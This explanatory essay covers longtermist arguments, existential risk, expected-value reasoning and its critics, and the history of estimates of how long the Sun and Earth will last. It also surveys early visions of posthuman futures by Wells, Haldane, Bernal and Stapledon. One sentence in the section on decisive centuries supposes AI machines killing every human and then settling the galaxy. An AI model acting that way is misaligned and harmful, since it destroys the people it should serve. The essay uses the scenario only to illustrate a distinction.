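# Why the long-run future could be vast and why this century may decide whether posthuman intelligence spreads

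## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Intelligent life on Earth may still be near the start of its history. The Sun has billions of years of fuel left and the universe should long outlast it, so if people or their successors survive, almost everything they ever do lies ahead of them. Some scientists and philosophers also claim that events of the twenty-first century could decide whether that long future happens. The British cosmologist Martin Rees (2002) combined these two ideas in *The science of eternity*, an article for general readers, and philosophers have since examined the steps in more detail. The argument has four premises.

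1. The time ahead is enormous.
2. Life from Earth could spread beyond the planet and change into posthuman forms.
3. Events of this century could start that spread or prevent it for good.
4. The loss of that future would matter.

If all four premises hold, the present century matters far more than its length would suggest. But any one of them can fail while the case for the others stands. The universe, or our region of it, could end early because of physics we don't yet know. Even with enough time, the distances between stars could be too great for any kind of traveller to cross. If spread is possible, this century still might not decide whether it happens, because people in the year 3000 could be the ones to begin it and a disaster in 2090 would only delay it. Someone could also accept the first three premises but deny that an empty galaxy would be a loss, since nobody would exist to regret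 it. Premise 3 does depend partly on premise 2, because nobody can start or stop a spread that was never possible. Even if spread is impossible, though, a catastrophe could still cut off whatever future life had on Earth.

Related arguments for longtermism assume less. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, defends strong longtermism, the view that in many situations the effect on the far future is the most important feature of an action. It combines the number of people who could live in the future with the moral claim that an effect matters equally whenever it occurs. *Longtermism*, an introduction by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, includes the further premise that people now have an opportunity to affect how the far future goes. Both arguments would work with enough ordinary humans on Earth, so a reader who thinks interstellar travel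 is a fantasy can still be a longtermist. The four-premise argument assumes more, because it concerns the spread of posthuman intelligence beyond Earth and holds that a single century may decide whether that happens.

### A time scale in powers of ten

The argument covers spans that differ by factors of millions, and powers of ten make them easier to tell apart than words such as "billion" and "trillion", which sound alike. The small raised number, called the exponent, counts the zeros, so 10³ is a thousand and 10⁹ is a billion. Multiplying two powers of ten adds their exponents (10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴), and dividing subtracts them. A difference of one in the exponent is a factor of ten, or one "order of magnitude".

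| Span | Years | At 1 millimetre per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded history | 5 × 10³ | 5 millimetres |
| *Homo sapiens* so far | 3 × 10⁵ | 30 centimetres |
| The Earth so far | 4.5 × 10⁹ | 4.5 kilometres |
| From now until the last ordinary stars burn out | about 10¹⁴ | 100,000 kilometres |

Ordinary stars are those that, like the Sun, shine by fusing hydrogen. The smallest burn so slowly that they will keep shining long after the Sun has died. On the scale in the last column, a century is a tenth of a millimetre, about the thickness of a sheet of paper, and the era of ordinary stars stretches a quarter of the way to the Moon. 10¹⁴ is a hundred thousand times 10⁹, though the exponents can make the difference look modest. The Earth's whole past is less than one twenty-thousandth as long as the era of ordinary stars.

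"Enormous" in premise 1 can therefore mean very different things. A typical species lasts roughly a million years, according to *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a paper on how to compare ways of improving the far future. If humans lasted that long, they would have about 700,000 years left. That is 140 times the length of recorded history, but less than a hundred-millionth of the time that stars will keep shining.

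### Posthumans and existential risk

A posthuman is a descendant or creation of humanity, biological or electronic, that differs from present humans at least as much as one species differs from another. A lineage of settlers on Mars would qualify if they had rewritten their own genes until they could no longer have children with people on Earth. An electronic mind would also qualify if it were different enough from ours. Rees, in *Deep Time And The Far Future*, leaves open whether posthuman evolution will be organic or inorganic. He expects it to run much faster than natural selection, because genetic modification and machine intelligence do not require a million years of breeding. An article in BBC Science Focus, *Why AI could be our best soldier in the war on climate change*, compares the possible mental distance between posthumans and people to that between people and slime mould.

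The term "posthuman" is neutral. Posthumans might be wiser and happier than people, or they might have no experiences at all, which is one reason premise 4 does not follow from premise 2.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of most of what the future could have held. The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), in which "humanity" means intelligent life that originated on Earth, including successors that differ from us. Under this definition, the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* would not be a catastrophe if people slowly became something else that flourished. Bostrom also suggests that permanently preventing any such change could itself be an existential catastrophe, a judgement that people attached to the human form will reject.

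Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that extinction alone is too narrow a definition, because some disasters would leave people alive and still ruin nearly everything. Nuclear war might reduce a small remnant to subsistence for ever, or a totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to control the whole world permanently. Bostrom's examples include a rich and capable civilisation of machines that lack consciousness, in which there would arguably be no one to enjoy the wealth. Extinction itself counts as a catastrophe only if it is premature, since any civilisation must end when the universe runs out of usable energy.

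The definition covers only permanent losses, so it excludes even very long setbacks. A dark age of ten thousand years would be terrible to live through, but if civilisation then recovered, it would take up one centimetre of the scale above. Bostrom describes even a delay of several million years as brief in this context. The phrase "most of what the future could have held" is harder to pin down, because applying it requires a view about which futures are good. Some moral views do not count premature extinction as a great loss. Greaves's examples include views that give a very strong priority to preventing suffering, and the view that humans do more harm to other animals than their own lives can make up for.

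### Two ways for a century to be decisive

A century could be decisive because it decides whether there is a long future. Extinction in 2080 would rule one out, and founding settlements that could carry on if the Earth were lost might secure one.

A century could also be decisive by settling who or what spreads, and with which values, even if humanity never came close to extinction. It might produce a treaty that divides up the planets, or the design of the first machines able to run a government. Its importance would then come from lock-in, a state in which some values or institutions become fixed for a very long time.

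A forum comment, *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, defines the value of the future as its average value over time multiplied by how long it lasts. An action can raise either factor. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* presents the same idea as a graph of value against time, where the area under the curve is the future's total value. A catastrophe ends the curve early, while a change of values raises or lowers the rest of it.

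An action can also raise one factor and lower the other. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, makes this exact. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value to expect from the future if the world does avoid it, and treat a catastrophe as worth zero. Write P₀ and K₀ for their values if nobody acts, and P₁ and K₁ for their values after some action. The action then changes the expected value of the future by

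(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

The first term is the value gained by making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the value gained or lost by changing how good the surviving future is. The essay's example is a world in which small terrorist groups can build weapons that would kill everyone, with a 1 per cent chance of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the danger, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control, lowering the value of the future by 5 per cent at every later time. If a future without the government is worth 100, the formula gives 0.01 × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100), or 1 − 5 = −4, a net loss. The percentages are invented, so the example shows only that a policy can improve the chance of survival and still be bad on balance.

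How much we could gain by ensuring survival, and how much by improving the future if we survive, depends on a guess about how well things will go by default. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) supposes an 80 per cent chance of survival, followed by a future only a tenth as good as the best feasible one. Making survival certain would then add 2 per cent of the best feasible value (0.2 × 0.1), while making the future after survival as good as possible would add 72 per cent (0.8 × 0.9). The second gain is 36 times the first only because the default future is assumed to be so poor. If it were nine tenths as good as the best, ensuring survival would be the larger gain. Forethought also concedes that improving a future is probably harder than protecting it.

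The distinction between the two kinds of decision differs from the distinction between existential and other risks. Permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, but it would still leave a long future. If artificially intelligent machines killed every human and then settled the galaxy, humans would be extinct, but a civilisation of human origin would have a long future. Whether most of the value had been lost would depend on what the machines were like.

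### Expected value

Premises 1 and 2 describe only what could happen. To derive a reason for acting now, most writers use expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying £500, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 50 pence.

Bostrom estimates that 10¹⁶ future lives of about a hundred years each are possible on Earth. This assumes that the planet stays habitable for a billion years with a billion people alive at any one time, which gives 10¹⁸ years of life in total. He regards this as the most conservative of his estimates, since it leaves out both space settlement and minds that run on computers.

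Now suppose that this future has only a 1 per cent chance. The other 99 per cent goes to a short future of another thousand years, with ten billion people alive at a time, which comes to 10¹¹ lives. Counting each life as one unit of value, the expected value is

0.99 × 10¹¹ + 0.01 × 10¹⁶ ≈ 10¹¹ + 10¹⁴ ≈ 10¹⁴.

The unlikely future accounts for 99.9 per cent of the expected number of lives. A forecaster who ignored it would probably be right about what happens but would understate that number by a factor of a thousand. Bostrom concludes that lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would be worth 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives, a hundred times as much as saving a million people.

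Critics attack this step more than any other in the arithmetic, and some of them dispute the probability it uses. In the sum above, the long future stops dominating once its probability falls below about one in 100,000, so it matters whether 1 per cent is a cautious estimate or far too high. The philosopher David Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, objects to the habit of granting strong claims about the far future a "nontrivial" probability without new evidence for them. There are countless such claims, most of them incompatible with one another, so most must have very low probabilities. Even if three independent assumptions are each granted 1 per cent, their joint probability is one in a million, which is below the level at which the long future dominates the sum.

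Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the writers Thorstad criticises, replies that people reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and that anyone who is nearly certain about the limits of technology centuries from now must defend that view too. This is a fair reply to anyone who puts the probability of a vast future at practically zero, but it does not show that the probability is as high as 1 per cent.

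Other critics would accept the numbers and reject the rule. They doubt that anyone should give up a sure benefit for a minute chance of an immense one. The Global Priorities Institute's summary of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* illustrates the worry with a choice between spending $1 billion for a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and using the money to help many people now with near-certainty. Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to be willing to take such bets however small the chance, provided the payoff is large enough. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that avoiding it also creates problems. For instance, a person who refuses all such bets may have to judge which of two gambles is better by remote events that no present choice can affect, even events in ancient Egypt. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, takes the middle position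 that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most sweeping versions of fanaticism and of its opposite. If that is right, two reasonable people could agree on every figure and still disagree about what to do.

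## How long the Sun and the Earth will last: estimates from 1862 to 2026

Premise 1, that the time ahead is enormous, had little support from physics in 1862, when the Glasgow physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, published an estimate of how long the Sun could have been shining. When scattered matter falls together, the energy of its fall turns into heat, and Kelvin argued that the Sun had formed hot in this way and had been cooling ever since. Burning would have supplied far less energy, because a Sun made entirely of the most energetic chemicals known would have burned out in about 3,000 years. The German physicist Hermann Helmholtz had proposed in 1854 that the Sun was still shrinking, and so releasing heat. The historian Helge Kragh (2021) explains in *Reluctant Pioneer of Nuclear Astrophysics* that this contraction theory was the standard view from about 1865 to 1905, although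 astronomers never detected the shrinkage it predicted, about 35 metres a year.

A short sum gives the scale of the energy. Bringing a mass M together from far apart into a ball of radius R releases roughly GM²/R, where G is the constant that sets the strength of gravity. Dividing by L, the energy the Sun radiates each second, gives the time for which gravity could have kept it shining. In kilograms, metres and seconds,

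GM²/(RL) = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × (1.99 × 10³⁰)² / (6.96 × 10⁸ × 3.83 × 10²⁶) ≈ 10¹⁵ seconds,

or about 30 million years. The exact figure depends on how the mass is spread through the Sun. A ball of uniform density needs an extra factor of three fifths, which brings the answer down to 19 million years, and Kelvin's own figure for a uniform Sun was 20 million. He took 10 million as a lower limit, since much of the heat could have escaped while the Sun was forming, and allowed 50 or 100 million because the real Sun is denser towards its centre.

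Geologists wanted far more time than this. Charles Darwin had estimated that the Weald, a district of southern England, took 300 million years to erode. Kelvin thought Darwin was more likely to have misjudged the sea's effect on chalk cliffs than physicists were to have misjudged the Sun. He applied the same reasoning to the future, concluding in the article's last paragraph (reprinted in his *Popular Lectures and Addresses*, 1889) that the Earth's inhabitants cannot enjoy the light and heat they need "for many million years longer", unless nature holds "sources now unknown to us". This did not depress Kelvin. He believed that the universe was endless and that a creative power lay behind life, so the cooling of one star would not determine the destiny of intelligent beings. Even ten million more years would be 2,000 times the length of recorded history, so on his figures most of history could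 still lie ahead.

### From gravity to fusion

The British astronomer Arthur Eddington (1920), in *The Internal Constitution of the Stars*, called the contraction theory an "unburied corpse". One of his arguments used Delta Cephei, a star that brightens and fades about every five days. If the star were contracting fast enough to power its own light, this cycle should shorten by 40 seconds a year. Astronomers had observed the star since 1785 and found that the cycle changed by at most a tenth of a second a year. Another energy source had to be making the star last at least 400 times longer than contraction allowed.

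Eddington suggested that stars get their energy by building helium out of hydrogen. The chemist Francis Aston had just shown that a helium atom weighs slightly less than the four hydrogen atoms that go into it. Eddington put the loss at one part in 120, or about 0.8 per cent, and the modern figure is 0.7 per cent. By Einstein's E = mc², the missing mass must come out as energy, and Eddington calculated that a star would have enough if hydrogen made up only 5 per cent of its mass. He added that people might one day control this power for the well-being of the human race "or for its suicide".

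Kragh writes that Eddington wavered throughout the 1920s between fusion and a rival idea, in which protons and electrons destroy each other completely. Critics objected that stars were too cool for protons to overcome their electrical repulsion, and Eddington told them to go and find "a hotter place". Quantum mechanics later showed that protons can fuse at temperatures that had seemed far too low, and in 1939 the physicist Hans Bethe worked out the reactions that power the stars.

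The Sun's lifetime then follows from its mass. Eddington's 1926 book, which has the same title as his address, *The internal constitution of the stars*, puts the energy equivalent of the whole Sun at about 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ joules, enough for 15 trillion years at the present output. Fusion releases only 0.7 per cent of the mass it uses, and only about a tenth of the Sun is hydrogen close enough to the hot centre to fuse during the Sun's stable life. So

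15 × 10¹² × 0.007 × 0.1 ≈ 10¹⁰ years.

That is more than 300 times the estimate based on gravity. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old, so it has more than five billion years left. Kelvin's arithmetic was correct, but his conclusion was wrong because the Sun has a source of energy that was unknown at the time.

### Three dates

The Sun has enough fuel for about five billion years, but that figure is a poor guide to how long anyone could live on the Earth. Popular accounts often conflate three events that will happen at very different times.

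| Event | Years from now | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Land plants die out | 0.5 to 1.9 billion, on estimates since 1992 | Too little carbon dioxide, or too much heat |
| The Earth starts to lose its oceans | 1 to 2.2 billion | Water vapour builds up in a hotter atmosphere |
| The Sun swells into a red giant | 5.4 to 7.6 billion | The hydrogen at its centre runs out |

All three happen because the Sun changes as it ages. Turning hydrogen into helium makes the core denser, which speeds up fusion. In *Distant future of the Sun and Earth revisited*, Schröder and Smith (2008) calculate that the Sun began with 70 per cent of its present brightness and now brightens by about 1 per cent every 110 million years, or about 10 per cent over the next billion years.

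Once the hydrogen in the core has run out, fusion moves into a shell around the core and the Sun's outer layers expand. In Schröder and Smith's model the Sun grows to 256 times its present radius, which is 1.2 times the present distance from the Earth to the Sun. Whether it swallows the Earth depends on two opposing effects. One is that the giant Sun sheds gas, which weakens its pull and lets the Earth drift outward. By the time the Sun is largest, it has 0.668 of its present mass. If nothing else acted on the Earth, its distance would vary inversely with the Sun's mass, so it would settle at 1/0.668 ≈ 1.5 times its present distance, beyond the Sun's surface.

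Tides work in the other direction. The Earth's gravity raises a slight bulge on the Sun, much as the Moon raises one in the sea. Because the swollen Sun hardly rotates, the bulge trails behind the Earth and pulls it back, so the Earth spirals inward. This drag grows with the sixth power of the ratio of the Sun's radius to the Earth's distance, which makes it negligible today and severe when the two are nearly equal. Near the end, the drag would remove all the Earth's orbital momentum in about 2.6 million years, and losing a tenth is enough to bring the planet down into the Sun. Schröder and Smith find that the drag is strong enough for the Sun to swallow the Earth 7.59 billion years from now, about 500,000 years before the Sun reaches full size, although a planet that started 15 per cent farther out would survive.

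Later work has made the Earth's fate less certain. Lanza, Lebreton and Sallard (2023), in *Residual eccentricity of an Earth-like planet orbiting a red giant Sun*, also predict that the Sun will swallow the Earth, but find the timing partly random because churning gas inside the Sun disturbs the planet's orbit. Esseldeurs, Mathis and Decin (2026), in *The fate of Earth during the Sun's giant phases*, calculated the tides from the internal structure of giant stars instead of using the older simplified formula. They found weaker tidal drag, and in their model the Earth survives both the Sun's first expansion and a later one. With the older formula, the Sun swallows the Earth during the later expansion. The Earth's survival also depends on how much gas the Sun has shed by then. L2 Puppis, a nearby star that probably resembles the Sun at that stage, should help to settle this, but the two published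 estimates of how fast it is losing gas differ by a factor of about 80. Esseldeurs and colleagues think the Earth is likely to survive, but acknowledge that the orbits of some double stars suggest stronger tides than their model predicts.

Even if the Earth narrowly escaped being engulfed by the Sun, nothing on its surface would survive, because the Sun would be more than 2,000 times as bright as it is today.

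The oceans will disappear much sooner. A warmer sea evaporates faster, and water vapour traps heat. When enough vapour reaches the upper atmosphere, ultraviolet light splits the water molecules and their hydrogen escapes into space. Climate scientists call this slow loss a moist greenhouse. In a runaway greenhouse, warming and evaporation reinforce each other until the oceans are gone. Schröder and Smith expect the oceans to start evaporating in about a billion years, a figure they call rough. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, cite one detailed climate model in which the runaway starts at 1.1 billion years and another in which it starts at 2.19 billion. Because such models can differ by a factor of two, every date that depends on them is uncertain, including those for plants.

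### Why a brighter Sun may starve plants

Plants could die out while the oceans are still full, because of the carbonate-silicate cycle, which moves carbon between the air and the rocks.

1. Volcanoes release carbon dioxide, which traps heat.
2. Rain dissolves some of the gas and becomes slightly acidic. It reacts with silicate rocks, and rivers carry the products, calcium and bicarbonate, to the sea.
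3. Sea creatures turn them into shells of calcium carbonate, which build up on the seabed.
4. The movement of the Earth's plates carries the seabed down into the mantle. Heat and pressure turn the carbonate back into silicate rock, and the carbon dioxide returns through volcanoes.

Weathering, the chemical attack on rock in step 2, speeds up in a warmer climate. It then removes more carbon dioxide from the air, which cools the planet. The cycle works as a thermostat, but it takes about half a million years to respond, far too slow to help with present-day climate change.

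As the Sun brightens over a billion years, the thermostat can hold the temperature steady only by keeping less and less carbon dioxide in the air. In simulations by Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 400 parts per million of carbon dioxide gives today's average temperature of about 15°C. Keeping that temperature would require carbon dioxide to fall to 135 parts per million in half a billion years, 34 in a billion, 6 in one and a half billion, and less than 0.5 in two billion. Plants build their tissues from this gas, and below some level they cannot grow. If the thermostat is weak, carbon dioxide stays higher and heat threatens plants instead.

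### Estimates since 1982

James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield made the first estimate of this kind in 1982 and gave the biosphere another 100 million years. They assumed that it would end when carbon dioxide fell to 150 parts per million, which they took as the minimum for C3 photosynthesis, the process most plants use. Ken Caldeira and James Kasting pointed out in 1992 that some plants, such as maize and sugar cane, use a different process, called C4, which concentrates carbon dioxide inside the leaf and works down to about 10 parts per million. Using that limit and a better climate model, they estimated that plants would have too little carbon dioxide to survive in 0.9 billion years, and that any plants that survived the shortage would die from heat in 1.5 billion years, when the average temperature would pass 50°C.

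For the next three decades most estimates stayed between 0.5 and 1.3 billion years. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because many of the later studies reused Caldeira and Kasting's climate model or a closely related one, as Haqq-Misra and Wolf point out, and most also assumed that weathering responds strongly to temperature.

Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, changed that assumption. The standard formula for the rate of weathering, compared with today's, is

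W = exp(ΔT/Tₑ) × (p/p₀)ᵝ.

Here ΔT is the warming since pre-industrial times, and p/p₀ is the amount of carbon dioxide in the soil compared with its level then. Tₑ is the warming that would multiply weathering by about 2.7, so a large Tₑ means that weathering responds weakly to temperature. β measures how strongly it responds to carbon dioxide. Over long periods weathering has to remove as much carbon dioxide as volcanoes release, so if volcanic activity is steady, W stays at 1 and p/p₀ = exp(−ΔT/(βTₑ)). With the values in most earlier studies, Tₑ = 13.7 degrees and β = 0.25, a warming of 10 degrees cuts carbon dioxide in the soil to about a nineteenth of its pre-industrial level. With newer values of 31 degrees and 0.41, the same warming cuts it to a little under half.

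Plants also slow the decline. Their roots add carbon dioxide to the soil and speed up weathering, which removes carbon dioxide from the air. When plants start to fail, weathering slows and carbon dioxide in the air can rise again for a time. In Graham and colleagues' main result, heat kills plants before they starve, 1.6 billion years from now if they cannot survive above 50°C and 1.86 billion years from now if their limit is 65°C.

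There is good evidence against the 50°C limit, since a shrub in Death Valley photosynthesises fastest at 47°C and nearly as fast at 50°C. The evidence for 65°C is weaker. It comes from a grass that grows near hot springs and withstood that temperature for ten hours a day for weeks, but only with the help of a fungus that carried a virus. The 65°C was also the temperature of the soil around its roots. The 1.86 billion years is best read as an upper limit, because plants lasted from 0.5 to 1.86 billion years across the range of weathering values that the study tested.

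That model left out the weathering of rock on the ocean floor, which Zhu, Graham and Abbot added in December 2025 in *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*. Seafloor weathering makes almost no difference unless it responds strongly to temperature. In that case, it shortens the total by about 300 million years, to 1.5 billion, and starvation again becomes the cause of death.

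Zhu and colleagues also let volcanic activity vary at random, running 10,000 simulations for each setting with strong seafloor weathering. When the variation was small, under 1 per cent of the simulations lost their plants within 800 million years. When it was very large, 84 per cent did, though that setting is hard to believe because volcanoes often stopped almost completely. The setting that best matched three reconstructions of past volcanic activity fell between these and also produced a sizeable share of early extinctions. This result is less reassuring than the paper's title, but Zhu and colleagues still think plants will probably last more than a billion years.

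All these estimates relied on simple climate models that treat the Earth as a single point or a set of averages. Haqq-Misra and Wolf ran 29 simulations with a three-dimensional model that includes winds, clouds and the spread of heat between regions, and found that the simpler models generally overestimate the warming from a brighter Sun. They then worked out two extreme cases. In the first, a perfect thermostat keeps the temperature constant, and carbon dioxide falls to the old limit of 10 parts per million in 1.35 billion years. In the second, there is no thermostat and carbon dioxide stays constant, so the average temperature passes 50°C in 1.68 billion years and 65°C in 1.87 billion.

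Even in the starvation case, some plants might last until 1.84 billion years from now, if they can live on one part per million of carbon dioxide. Haqq-Misra and Wolf suggest that cacti and their relatives might, since they recycle carbon dioxide from their own respiration, and so might water plants that can take up bicarbonate. Haqq-Misra and Wolf call the limit tentative because nobody has tested it in the laboratory. Their simulations also model separate, settled climates, without a working carbon cycle to connect them. If the runaway greenhouse begins at 1.1 billion years, it would come before all of these dates.

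### Staying on the Earth for longer

Complex life on an unmanaged Earth therefore has roughly one to two billion years left, although the Sun will shine for another five or six billion. Microbes might survive near the poles and on high ground for about 2.8 billion years. Bostrom's conservative figure of 10¹⁶ future lives assumed a billion habitable years, which most of these estimates support. The rise in estimates from 0.9 to 1.87 billion years would only double his figure. The larger numbers in the argument depend on either keeping the Earth habitable with technology or leaving it.

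There are several proposals for the first. Schröder and Smith discuss a scheme by Korycansky, Laughlin and Adams (2001) to steer a large asteroid or similar body past the Earth about every 6,000 years, with each pass moving the planet slightly farther from the Sun. This would take little energy compared with interstellar travel, but a steering error could cause a collision that ends civilisation. Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, simulates removing gas from the Sun to slow its brightening. Removing 5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year, using about 1 per cent of the Sun's output for power, would keep the Earth in the habitable zone for 9.2 billion years instead of 1.7 billion.

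Harry also considers blocking out the Sun completely and lighting the Earth with fusion reactors floating in Jupiter and the other giant planets. Those planets hold about 4.9 × 10⁴⁰ joules of usable fuel and the Earth receives 5.4 × 10²⁴ joules of sunlight a year, so the supply would last

4.9 × 10⁴⁰ / 5.4 × 10²⁴ ≈ 9 × 10¹⁵ years,

some 90 times as long as ordinary stars will keep shining. The sum is correct, and it shows that fuel would not be the limit. Reliability might be. If the sunshade failed while the Sun was a red giant, everything on the Earth's surface would die within hours, and someone would have to keep it in repair for two million times the present age of the Earth.

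If the deadline is a billion years away, a civilisation that put off the work for a million years would use up only a thousandth of the time available, so the ageing of the Sun gives no reason to think that this century is decisive.

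## How the present came to be seen as a decisive period, 1902 to 1994

The belief that the present is decisive has other origins. The novelist H. G. Wells expressed part of this belief in a lecture at the Royal Institution in London on 24 January 1902. In the text reissued as *The Discovery of the Future* (Wells, 1913), he tells his audience that they are living at the start of "the greatest change that humanity has ever undergone", but he did not think that anything they did would decide how it turned out.

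Wells took from Darwin the idea that "man is not final". Evolution had turned slime between the tides into people, and he saw no reason for it to stop there. He expected further change because the conditions of life were altering faster every century, and he believed no species had ever lived through changing conditions without changing itself. He also expected people to attempt "a deliberate improvement of the blood and character of the race", which his contemporaries called eugenics. He foresaw a world state within two hundred to a thousand years. He described what lay beyond it only through an image of beings who stand on the Earth as on a footstool and reach out among the stars.

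Wells also listed ways human history could end early: a collision with some mass from space, a disease that killed everyone instead of a fifth of the population, poison from a comet, gas from inside the Earth, new predators, a drug or a madness. Science could rule out none of these. He thought the Sun was reasonably certain to cool, as it was under the contraction theory that astronomers then accepted. He then set all these possibilities aside in what he openly called an act of faith.

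Wells also thought in 1902 that people could do little to change the future. He held that the events of the year 4000 are as fixed as those of 1600, and that history would have gone much the same way if Caesar and Napoleon had been swapped at birth with other people. The Spectator (1902) singled out the remark about Napoleon in its report of the lecture. On Wells's view, a period can bring enormous change without being decisive, because no generation can squander the future.

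### Three visions, 1927 to 1930

Physics had ruled out Wells's frozen Earth by the time the biologist J. B. S. Haldane (1927) took up the subject in *Possible Worlds and Other Essays*. Haldane expected the Sun to last at least another million million years, some 200 times the modern figure, so in his essay "The Last Judgment" the Moon brings about the end of the world instead.

Tides act as a brake on the Earth's rotation, and the same force pushes the Moon slowly outward. Left alone, by Haldane's figures, the day would take 50 billion years to become as long as the month. In his story people run their civilisation on tidal power, which presses the brake harder. By the year five million they draw 50 million million horsepower, against a natural braking of 20 thousand million. That is 2,500 times the natural rate, and

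5 × 10¹⁰ / 2,500 = 2 × 10⁷ years,

which is close to the 17.8 million years that the story allows. The Sun's tides then go on slowing the Earth until the day is longer than the month. From that point the tides drag the Moon inward instead of pushing it away, and it finally breaks up and buries the tropics under kilometres of rock. Everyone on the Earth dies, about 39 million years from now.

In Haldane's story, humans had known for millions of years that the disaster was coming, but most of them minded the death of their species less than their own. A few hundred thousand disagreed and spent ten thousand years breeding a race that could live on a tenth of the oxygen, at a body temperature six degrees higher. They sent 1,734 projectiles to Venus, and 11 landed safely. The settlers changed so fast that the crew of the last projectile could no longer have fertile children with them, which makes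 the settlers posthuman in the strictest sense. They have a radio sense that keeps every individual under the voice of the community day and night, and they have bred out pity. They are now breeding dwarfs a tenth of human height to settle Jupiter, and later plan to bring all the usable matter in the galaxy under their control.

The Venusian narrator puts the galaxy's remaining life at 80 million million years, two million times as long as humans had lasted on the Earth, and concludes that the end of the old world was "an episode of entirely negligible importance". This is an early example of weighing a catastrophe against the length of the future, although he can be so calm only because a colony had escaped. He also refuses to add up happiness across people, an addition that later writers would rely on. Happiness "does not summate", he says, so ten million happy people are not a million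 times better than ten. Haldane did not share all of these views, and placed his own ideal somewhere between the pleasure-seekers of the Earth and the "monstrous ant-heap" on Venus.

In his epilogue, he writes that humanity will escape the end of its world if it can enlarge its will as it has enlarged its intellect, and will otherwise perish. But the deadline for this choice is tens of millions of years away, and nothing in the essay suggests that people in the 1920s had to make it.

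The physicist J. D. Bernal (1929), in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, thought breeding too slow and too limited by "the possibilities of flesh and blood", and proposed surgery instead. A person would live for 60 to 120 years in an ordinary body, with time for dancing, poetry and love. Surgeons would then move the brain into a short cylinder, give it an artificial blood supply and connect it to whatever sense organs and limbs its work required. Such a brain might last three hundred to a thousand years. Bernal reasoned that if nerves could send signals to a machine, they could also send them to another brain, so several minds could join into one that replaced its members as they died and never died itself. His furthest speculation was that minds might give up bodies altogether and communicate by radiation as scattered atoms in space.

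These beings would live away from planets. Bernal calculated that the Earth catches only one two-billionth of the Sun's energy, so a population living in open space could multiply its energy supply enormously. He described hollow globes ten miles across, built from asteroids, each with twenty or thirty thousand inhabitants floating freely inside. A globe with an interior eight miles across would hold about 270 cubic miles of air. Spread over open country in a layer 50 feet deep, that air would cover some 28,000 square miles, which supports his claim that a globe would be as roomy as a countryside 150 miles square. Competition for sunlight would eventually push some of the globes out to other stars.

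Bernal suggested that the scientists and technicians, perhaps a tenth of the population, might leave the Earth and become a separate species, while everyone else stayed behind in comfort, in effect in a well-run "human zoo". He gave this scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance".

Bernal came closest of these early writers to calling his own time decisive. He wrote that the present was "a very critical one" for the evolution of human desire. Psychology had just begun to show what desires are, and he saw two ways in which people might use the knowledge. They might satisfy their simple wants so completely that they settled permanently into eating, singing and making love, or they might free the energy wasted on inner conflict and use it to remake themselves and the universe. The first outcome would be a kind of lock-in, in which contentment closed off the long future without anyone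 having to die. The argument relied heavily on Freud, and in a 1968 foreword Bernal called that part of the book too Freudian and expected other ideas to replace it.

Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930) tells the longest of these stories, covering two billion years and eighteen human species. Evolution produces the next species after ours, but later species begin to design their successors. The Third Men build giant brains, which then design the species that succeeds them. A falling Moon drives humanity to Venus, and trouble with the Sun later drives it to Neptune, where the Last Men live. Progress is unsteady, and whole species collapse into dark ages that last far longer than recorded history.

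The narrator, one of the Last Men, identifies a "critical time" within a century of the First World War, when slightly better luck or more self-control might have let the party of peace prevail and spared the First Men, meaning us, an aeon of darkness. Our failure ruins us, but seventeen more species follow, so in this story it would be an immense disaster but not an existential catastrophe. Stapledon's preface describes the book as an attempt at myth, not prophecy, and explains that he had our race destroy itself "for aesthetic purposes".

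### Extinction as something people could cause

Haldane and Stapledon had imagined people causing their own ruin before the atomic bomb existed, but Haldane's tide machines took millions of years to do it. After 1945 people had weapons that could kill on a vast scale in an afternoon, and physicists who knew those weapons well began to discuss human extinction as a practical matter. Edward Teller wrote in 1947 that a war fought with greatly improved atomic weapons might "endanger the survival of man". Two years later Robert Oppenheimer and other advisers to the United States government opposed building the hydrogen bomb because of the "extreme danger to mankind". Teller went on to champion that bomb, so people on both sides of the dispute had seen the danger.

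In *The Fate of the Earth*, the American journalist Jonathan Schell (1982) argued that human extinction would involve two losses, the deaths of the several billion people alive and "the cancellation of all future generations". He considered the second in a sense even larger. Schell thought people confuse the two because a nuclear war would inflict both at once. For decades, most discussion had considered only the first.

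He separated them with two imaginary disasters. In one, a nuclear war kills billions but leaves a few million survivors, who may in time repopulate the Earth. In the other, a substance makes everybody sterile but does no other harm, so nobody dies early, but the species gradually dies out. Anyone who finds the second disaster terrible must care about something besides deaths. They may care about the people who will never be born, but they might instead be thinking of the last people alive, who would grow old in a world without children and find that much of their work seemed pointless.

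According to van Munster and Sylvest's reappraisal of his work, Schell came to regard extinction as a defining feature of the nuclear age. In his book, he wrote much less about limited nuclear wars or the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. This is a real drawback of thinking mainly about the worst case, because a war that kills fifty million people can look minor beside extinction.

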